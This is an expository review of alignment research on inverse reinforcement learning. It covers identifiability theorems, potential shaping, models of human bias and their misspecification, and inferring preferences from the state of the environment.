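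Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of inferring people's preferences. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A small set of these might be enough for a machine to infer preferences.

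They suggest that it might also help to look at how a person decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win his money and expect to because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. These opposite motives lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her reasoning used her cards or his manner, but only if the observer knew what the symbols in her reasoning meant.

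In the comments on the series copy of Armstrong's essay, Armstrong and a reader disagreed about how many assumptions would be enough. The reader thought that ordinary examples, such as picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, would eliminate large numbers of dangerous reward functions. Armstrong agreed that any single bad reward function was easy to reject, but said that a great many would remain, and that supplying enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader then proposed scoring each planner-reward pair on how well it accounted for a set of good and bad examples, with penalties for complexity. Somebody would have to label those examples, and the labels would be normative assumptions of the kind the theorem requires. The number of labels a system would need is still an open question.

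### The older ambiguity, with a known planner

IRL researchers had long known that behaviour does not determine a reward function, but they were studying a different problem, in which the planner is assumed. They usually assumed perfect or noisy rationality and asked which reward functions would lead such a planner to the observed policy. Russell pointed out in 1998 that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

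Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this older ambiguity from their own. Part of the older ambiguity does not matter, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the person's order of preference the same. Observing an optimal agent in a sufficiently wide range of environments can remove the rest. When the planner is unknown, extra environments may not help, because a different planner can always account for the new behaviour.

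The best-known source of ambiguity under a known planner is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It replaces a reward function R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, but it must be zero where the process ends.

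Suppose a woman leaves her office for either a café or a gym and then goes home, where the day ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 1 at the office, 10 at the café, and 0 at the gym and at home.

| | Under R | Under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Office to café | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 10 |
| Café to home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Office to gym | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Gym to home | 3 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |
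| Total by way of the café | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Total by way of the gym | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 |

R′ gives a large reward for arriving at the café and a large penalty for leaving it. These cancel, and both totals fall by 1, the potential of the office, so the gym's total is still higher by 0.7. Observing this woman will never distinguish R from R′. But an AI that maximised R′ with the same discount factor would also make the choices that are best under R, so this ambiguity is much less dangerous than confusing R with −R.

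### What the later theorems recover

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy under one common model of noisy rationality. In their model, a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random, and a known number λ sets the size of the bonus. She takes every action at least occasionally. The observer knows her policy, her discount factor and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that each action leads to each next state. Then for any function v on the states, exactly one reward function produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

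f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. Since v can be anything, the policy leaves one number undetermined for each state. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, three per state, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so ten numbers are missing. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the person's choices reveal only the combination.

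Observing a second person who has the same reward function but a different discount factor can distinguish R from the R′ in the table. With λ set to 1 in the café example, the woman goes to the café on about 33 per cent of evenings under either reward function. A less patient colleague with the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.5 would choose the café about 62 per cent of the time under R and 99 per cent under R′.

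Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two such sets of observations determine the reward function up to an added constant. Two different environments can be used instead of two discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the original reward function with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward function.

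The theorem also allows for cases where no reward function fits both people. This seems quite likely with real people, who may want different things and may not follow the model. Even when the model holds, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward function if the two environments are too similar. The observer also has to know λ. Not knowing it is only a small gap in the observer's knowledge of the planner, but the data then no longer determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling λ and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

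Soon after the first draft of that paper, Kuno Kim and colleagues published a closely related analysis. Their analysis covers the same kind of noisily rational person, but with a deadline, a fixed reward function, and actions with certain results. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less to her choices, so comparing her early and late behaviour can provide the same information as observing her in a second environment. Cao and colleagues describe and extend this analysis.

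Whether this works depends on the layout of the environment. Suppose the person can reach every state within four steps and return to her starting point in either two or three steps. Then, by Cao and colleagues' version of the result, ten steps are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. But if she must alternate between two groups of states, an observer can add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without changing her behaviour. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to actions with uncertain results and to known rewards at the deadline.

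*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines when the remaining ambiguity matters. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, a researcher who only wants that policy does not need to choose between them. The paper compares how much ambiguity about the reward function many kinds of data leave with how much is acceptable for different uses. All of its results assume unlimited data.

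| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly rational person, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for transitions that can never happen |
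| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons of this kind, in which someone says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, are also the usual data for RLHF. In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues use, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how far apart the options are. This advantage disappears if people's errors follow some other pattern.

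The ambiguity in the second row of the table can do more harm than potential shaping. Suppose a job application leads to an offer half the time. One reward function gives 10 for an offer and 0 for a rejection, and another gives the reverse. Both make applying worth 5 on average, so they predict the same behaviour. If the woman moves to a city where nine applications in ten succeed, the first makes applying worth 9 and the second makes it worth 1.

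Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new one. This source of ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on the outcome. The paper also shows that combining kinds of data can reduce ambiguity when each leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. Most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar aspects undetermined, so observing people in several environments is more promising.

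These theorems assume that people produce the data in the way the learning system expects, which Skalse and colleagues say is unlikely to be exactly true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied both problems together. They describe the ambiguity that remains under perfect rationality and two models of noisy rationality, and ask how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward function is wrong. Their work is meant for researchers who need to know what somebody really prefers, beyond being able to imitate them.

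Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 starts from the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described and adds an assumption to select one reward function. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the observer already knows the reward for one "anchor action" in each state. In the example with ten states and four actions, this supplies the ten missing numbers. But the optimal policy stays the same whatever values the observer gives the anchor actions. If the values are guesses, the method still returns a single reward function, but it may not be the person's own. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise uses a normalisation to pick one of the reward functions that produce the same behaviour.

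*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank reward functions, which is a kind of simplicity. This does not conflict with the result on Occam's razor, because fixing the planner rules out the degenerate pairs. The priors only select among reward functions that explain the behaviour with that planner, though the simplest of these may still not be the true one.

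Other recent papers extend the older theorems. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and shows that behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that occur with probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that if rewards depend only on the state, behaviour determines them up to a constant only in some environments. A survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a 2022 proof that learned rewards can transfer to a new environment even when the data do not fully identify them, provided the observed environments differ enough in a precise sense.

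*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players, one of whom responds to the other's strategy. A single observed pair of strategies may not determine the responding player's reward function. The paper therefore studies the easier problem of finding a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses, and shows that even this is sometimes impossible.

None of these results contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because each assumes a known planner or a family of planners narrow enough to analyse. They show how much someone could learn about what a person wants given a model of how she makes decisions, while the series was mainly about how to get such a model.

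### Where the identifiability research came from

The mathematics is much older than the series. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the cost function its controller minimises. They follow it through 1970s economics to Russell's 1998 paper and his work with Ng in 2000. One of their reasons for wanting the true reward function also comes from economics, where forecasts based on past behaviour can fail once a new policy changes the conditions people face. Their introduction and literature review mention neither Armstrong and Mindermann nor the series.

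Later work that builds on theirs has similar origins. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits the theorem on potential shaping to both Cao and colleagues and a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. That paper belongs to the study of dynamic discrete choice, in which economists infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions. The anchor actions come from the same field.

Skalse and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper when they describe IRL as inverting a model of how a person plans. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, cites it among attempts to learn that model from data. Skalse and Abate give the fullest account, crediting it with several impossibility theorems for the case in which a system learns the planner and the reward function together. All three also cite a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues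 on learning people's biases, which is not part of the series. Skalse and colleagues do not mention any of the essays in their review of related work.

Researchers on reward identifiability had ways to learn of the theorem other than the essay. Armstrong and Mindermann presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2018, weeks after Shah reposted the essay, so academics had a formal version to cite. Skalse was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Armstrong worked. The acknowledgements of the 2018 paper include Shah and two of Skalse's co-authors on the 2022 paper, Stuart Russell and Adam Gleave.

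The identifiability theorems therefore come from classical IRL and econometrics. Skalse and his co-authors cited Armstrong and Mindermann's work on a related problem, but I found no documented sign that they learned of it through the series. Skalse and Abate come closest to the series when they remark that nobody will ever realistically eliminate ambiguity and false assumptions from IRL, "except possibly in very narrow domains". This resembles the series' contrast between ambitious and narrow value learning, but they cite no source for the remark, and their own theorems are sufficient grounds for it.

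## Learning and modelling human mistakes

Christiano claimed that an AI that learns what people want by watching them can outperform them only if it knows where they go wrong. This claim runs through part one of the series, and it was a problem for a plan that researchers were discussing at the time. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version of the plan, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. Nobody has an accurate model of how people's wants lead to their actions, so the plan could only work if a roughly accurate model was good enough. Researchers still disagree about whether it would be.

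### How a nearly correct model goes wrong

Steinhardt and Evans looked at three things a model can get wrong about a person: what she can do, what she knows, and what she is planning. If a model wrongly assumes that she could have taken some action, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. If she takes a drug that is widely known to be useless, the model should infer different preferences depending on whether she believes the drug works, picked up the wrong pills, or wants the side effects.

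In their example, a woman does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys the work predicts her behavior correctly on 99 days. A second model includes the goal but wrongly predicts that she will rest every seventh day, so it is right on only 86 days and fits her behavior less well. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first model would predict that she would ignore it, and an AI acting on that model might bring her more boring work. The second model's mistake about rest days would do no harm in this case.

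Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that real data are richer than this. The way someone studies, for instance, may show that she is preparing for an exam. They thought the objection was reasonable but not decisive, and drew a comparison with the history of language modelling. Linguists think of sentences as trees, but the models that were then best at predicting the next word mostly treated text as a sequence.

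More varied data would include days with a shortcut, which would expose the error about the boring work. In his note to the essay, Shah similarly said that some of its worries disappear if the system has the person's entire policy. But the essay describes Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about his health, or think that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, so even unlimited data would not lead a standard IRL system to reject it. Steinhardt and Evans mentioned relying on the choices people make after long reflection as a possible remedy, but thought that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm was still a hard problem.

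### Boltzmann rationality

The noisy rationality that most IRL systems assume usually takes the form of Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available to her. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and chooses well from then on. β measures how reliable she is. When β is zero, she picks at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best action.

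Suppose tea is worth 2 to her and coffee is worth 1. If β is 1, she chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. If β is 3, the figure is about 95 per cent. An IRL system does this calculation backwards. If she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and the system assumes that β is 1, it infers that tea is worth 1 more than coffee. If it assumes that β is 3, it infers a difference of only a third, but it still ranks tea first.

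The model makes the best action the most likely one whatever the value of β, so it cannot represent somebody who usually makes the wrong choice. If Bob accepts 95 of every 100 cigarettes he is offered, a system that sets β to 1 will infer that smoking is worth about 2.9 more to him than refusing. If refusing is actually better for him, the system has the sign wrong, and observing more of his choices will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

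The trouble here comes more from the false model than from Bob's irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a biased person reveals more than a rational one. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about their worth from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one is larger, but only if the observer knows she is an optimist.

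### Learning the biases from data

If researchers cannot list people's biases, a system might be able to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea. It describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that explains his behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

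Shah and his co-authors simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes failed and sent the person sideways. One simulated person was rational and five were biased. The myopic person noticed only nearby rewards. The naive hyperbolic discounter set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated discounter foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The overconfident person underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident person made needless detours. The experiments included each of the six with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all.

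The team represented the person's planner with a value iteration network. This is a neural network whose structure is roughly based on a standard planning method, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The system can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour for a given set of rewards, or it can take a trained network and adjust the rewards instead.

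Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both a person's reward function and how she plans without additional assumptions. The team first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Even then, she could be trying to get the lowest score under a reversed reward function, so the team added one of two further assumptions.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the person's rewards are known in some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. In a 2020 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Shah called this version unrealistic but good for intuition. Algorithm 2 assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

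For comparison, the team trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person, without letting it adapt to the person it was watching. They also tried replacing the network with an exact calculation of a nearly rational person's plans. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward an AI would get by acting on the rewards each method inferred, averaged over ten runs.

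| Person observed | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Rational, no noise | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Sophisticated, no noise | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Rational, noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |
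| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. Algorithm 2 depended heavily on its starting point, and its score fell to 2.6 per cent when the team skipped the initial training on an optimal agent.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed. They concluded that the loss from using a network that plans only approximately "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future AI systems would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases. Their figures suggest a more positive conclusion. The exact planner averaged about 96 per cent on the six people without noise but only 48 per cent on the six with it, so across all twelve it did worse than both learning algorithms. Exact planning was much better only when its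 model of the person was roughly right, a condition that the series said nobody could count on.

The appendix also supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning about prediction. When the team moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the noise-free rational person's moves, the version of Algorithm 2 without the initial training was the most accurate, at 72.4 per cent, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 25.7 per cent of the moves. Several moves are often equally good, which makes the exact move hard to predict and may explain part of this gap.

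The experiment therefore makes the impossibility theorem less of an obstacle in practice, since fairly modest assumptions were enough to recover useful rewards. But it was run only in simulation, on one simple kind of task. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is also strong, as the paper acknowledges, because people probably use different shortcuts for different activities.

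Shah connected the experiment to the series himself. In July 2019 he posted a summary and discussion on the Alignment Forum, which CHAI announced in *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”* (2019). Shah's post links to *What is ambitious value learning?* and introduces the paper by briefly reviewing the debate about IRL, drawing on part one of the series. The slides for the conference talk, *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, present a similar debate as a conversation. One researcher proposes modelling people as noisily rational, and Christiano replies that this limits you to human performance.

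In the post, Shah explained why he was publishing progress on ambitious value learning after arguing that it was unlikely to work. He had done the research more than a year earlier, when he thought ambitious value learning was the only option and considered it "hard but not doomed". The experiment predates the series and so cannot be a result of it. Shah had since lost much of his hope for ambitious value learning, but he thought the paper contributed to narrow value learning. He still expected the impossibility theorem to be a problem only in theory, though he doubted that this method would be the way around it.

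The paper cites Christiano's essay and both essays on misspecification at their original addresses, not at their copies in the series. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) also cites an older version, listing Steinhardt and Evans's essay under its original date of 2017, alongside the paper on learning biases. These citations show that researchers used the arguments, but they do not show that anyone found them through Shah's collection.

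### When a simpler or less accurate model works better

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it helps to know which errors do the least harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two models of a person whom a robot is watching: a literal person, who simply pursues her goal, and a pedagogic person, who also tries to show the robot what the goal is. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. So if a robot assumes the person is pedagogic and sees her walk on the pavement, it will conclude that the grass is forbidden. That conclusion is far too strong if she is literal.

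Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer to assume a literal person. Suppose the human and the robot share a payoff:

1. When the human is teaching, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, because it has the right model.
2. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching human as with a literal one, because the teaching is meant for it.
3. When the human is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

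A literal robot paired with a human who teaches therefore never does worse than a robot that expects teaching but is paired with a literal human. The proof allows for irrational people, as long as their attempts to teach the literal robot do not make things worse.

They then used data from an earlier study in which 60 people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves. The literal robot inferred the rewards at least as well as the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, though in that case its lead was not statistically significant. Some people who were asked to teach may not have done so, but this does not fully explain the result. About 70 per cent of the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture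 reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways Milli and Dragan had not identified.

A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better than either one alone, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better than another at predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want. In their example, given here with some invented details, a robot watches a woman nine times to learn whether she wants tea or coffee. The three times she wants tea, she goes to the kettle twice and pauses in the doorway once. The six times she wants coffee, she goes to the coffee machine four times and pauses in the doorway twice.

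Model A has all these frequencies right. Model B swaps the two coffee frequencies, which makes the nine observations only a quarter as likely as they are under model A. But under model A, a pause is equally likely to mean tea or coffee, while under model B the odds are two to one for coffee. Two of the three pauses meant coffee, so the combined probability of the correct answers is 4/27 (about 0.15) under model B and 1/8 (about 0.13) under model A.

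Model B does better because its error happens to cancel another one. Both models start by assuming she wants tea as often as coffee, but she wants coffee twice as often. With the right starting odds, model A would do just as well. The example is artificial, but a real system is likely to contain several false assumptions, and correcting only one of them could make its inferences worse.

This result supports the series' pessimism about learning a mistake model by prediction. The proof about literal robots gives more reason for hope, because it identifies a simple assumption that is safer than a sophisticated one even when no one knows which is true. Milli and Dragan also suggested making robots easier for people to teach instead of building more elaborate models of people. They thanked Shah for comments on a draft but did not cite the series.

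### How large the errors can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate, given unlimited data. They count a model as robust to an error if the system still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Their weaker test for equivalence is that the two functions have the same optimal policies, and the stricter test is that they rank all policies in the same order.

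A system that assumes people are perfectly rational is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is considerably more robust. It passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. Under the stricter test, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. A third common model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on that bonus.

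None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, which Skalse and Abate found quite surprising, because researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a woman gives tomorrow's rewards half the weight of today's, a discount factor of 0.5. She takes a reward of 2 today over a reward of 3 tomorrow, because the later reward is worth only 1.5 to her now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that tomorrow's reward must be less than about 2.2. An AI that plans with a factor of 0.9 would wait if it knew the true rewards, since 3 × 0.9 is 2.7, but it takes today's reward if it acts on the inferred ones.

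These theorems support the 2018 pessimism, but by their standard a reward function that leads to slightly worse choices fails just as a disastrous one does. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that if the assumed discount factor was nearly right, the inferred rewards would presumably lead to similar behaviour, and they left this case for later work. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) addresses the size of the errors.

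In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the inferred rewards. They measured how far the model was from the person's real behaviour using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Their first theorem shows that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. When actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions the system observed. Hong and colleagues thought that such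 a person was unlikely to exist.

Their second theorem excludes her by requiring that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the person's rewards. More precisely, the logarithm of that probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as the reward parameters vary. Roughly speaking, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

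average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model

This divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. Halving it halves the largest error the theorem allows, so improving models of humans would be worthwhile even if no model was ever perfect.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who had a short-sighted discount factor, held a false belief about how their actions worked, or were still learning the task. In all these cases, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers then had ten people try to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate of the goal steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards a policy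 learned from their attempts.

This is evidence against the fear that any small error will be catastrophic, but the test was easy. The system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to explain. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem in which their smoothness condition fails. They warned that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

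A bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues prove that a wrong discount factor produces a divergence of at most 2|A|R / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the factors, where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 40. A model that assigns equal probability to all four actions diverges by only about 1.4 from a person who always takes the same one. The result fits Skalse and Abate's guess that small errors in the discount factor do limited harm, but in this example it doesn't show that the harm is small.

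Much of the recent work tries to correct particular errors in the model of the human. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases with a model of planning that takes people's attention into account. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which cites Skalse and Abate's theorems, lets how far people look ahead vary with their situation.

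*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to human feedback, and cites both Hong and colleagues and the 2019 experiment on learning biases. It lets β vary between responses. Earlier methods lowered β for a whole scenario when the scenario seemed likely to mislead people, which also reduced the weight of responses unaffected by the bias. Each of these projects specifies in advance the flaw to be corrected. This is closer to the middle ground that Shah and his co-authors recommended than to a general method for discovering how people err.

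Another way to limit the damage is to assume a limit on how irrational the person is. An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that in every environment the person behaves as if she wanted something close to what she really wants. This covers somebody who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or whose choices are more or less random than the system expects. Under this assumption, the learned reward function works about as well in new environments as the person does, apart from the ordinary error from limited data.

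That is a useful guarantee for a system meant to match a competent demonstrator. It does not ensure that the system will do better than she does, which Christiano thought required a model of her mistakes. It also does not cover Bob. A reward function that favours smoking explains his behaviour very well but is far from what he wants, and the system cannot tell from his behaviour that the assumption has failed.

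## Inferring preferences from the state of the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a record of a person's behavior. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed learning preferences from a single snapshot of an environment where a person has already acted. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot entering someone's home should be able to learn something about what that person wants by looking around.

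The idea is most useful for preferences that people don't think to mention. Suppose Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward function scores only reaching the door, the robot will walk into the vase and break it. Alice didn't mention the vase because it was already the way she wanted it. But she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it, which suggests she has been taking care to avoid it.

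### What an unbroken vase shows

Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to Alice caring about the vase and not caring. If she cares, there is a 95 per cent chance that the vase would still be intact. If she doesn't, the chance is 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

P(she cares | intact) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

so the robot should now be about 70 per cent sure that she cares. The evidence gets stronger with time. If these chances are for one month, and each month is independent of the last, the chances after two months are about 90 and 16 per cent, and the robot should be 85 per cent sure. But if the vase stands in a corner that Alice never visits, it would survive whether she cared or not, and finding it intact shows almost nothing.

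To reason this way, the robot has to know how the world works, including that vases break easily and do not mend themselves. It also has to know that dust settles without anyone's help, or it might conclude that Alice likes her vase dusty. Effort reveals preferences. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Even a visitor who has never seen one will be careful not to knock it down, because somebody obviously worked hard on it.

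### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), for small grid worlds in which the robot knows the result of every action. It has five steps:

1. The designer chooses some features of a state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + … + θₙfₙ(s), and the algorithm has to find Alice's weights θ.
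2. The algorithm assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that she was Boltzmann-rational, so that she was more likely to take better actions. For any weights, this gives the probability of each possible past, meaning each sequence of states and actions.
3. The robot sees only the final state, s₀. The algorithm therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ).
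4. It adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that makes s₀ more likely, a method called gradient ascent. For every past, it works out the adjustment that ordinary IRL would make after watching that past. It then averages these adjustments, giving more weight to the pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current weights.
5. It adds the inferred weights to those of the reward function that Alice specified, θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_specified, where λ sets the balance between them.

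The two chances in the vase example could come from a simple version of this model. Suppose Alice crossed the room once by one of five equally short routes, three of which go through the vase. If she puts no penalty on breaking it, she is equally likely to take any route, and the vase survives 40 per cent of the time. If she loses 3.35 points for breaking it, each route through the vase is about 0.035 (e^(−3.35)) times as likely as each route around it. The vase then survives with probability 2 / (2 + 3 × 0.035), or 95 per cent.

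RLSP searches over all possible penalties rather than choosing between these two. With no penalty, the model predicts 0.6 broken vases on average, while the pasts that fit the snapshot contain none. This difference pushes the penalty up. With a penalty of 3.35 points, the difference is only 0.05, so the push is much weaker. It never disappears, so the penalty would keep growing without a prior that favours small weights.

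The last step is a crude compromise. The inferred reward function will probably give s₀ the highest score of any state, so a robot that maximised it alone would usually do nothing. But Alice gives the robot instructions because she wants something to change. If her room is messy, a robot relying only on the snapshot would have no reason to tidy it, even if she had just asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) say in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask her what to do.

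Another method in the paper used the specified reward function as a starting guess for Alice's own. It performed about as well as adding the two reward functions and has the same conflict, because the specified reward predictably differs from what she has already arranged.

### Comparison with penalties on side effects

Other researchers were trying to prevent accidents like the broken vase by penalising a robot's impact on its surroundings. Their approach requires no knowledge of what people value, but it discourages changes that people want. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

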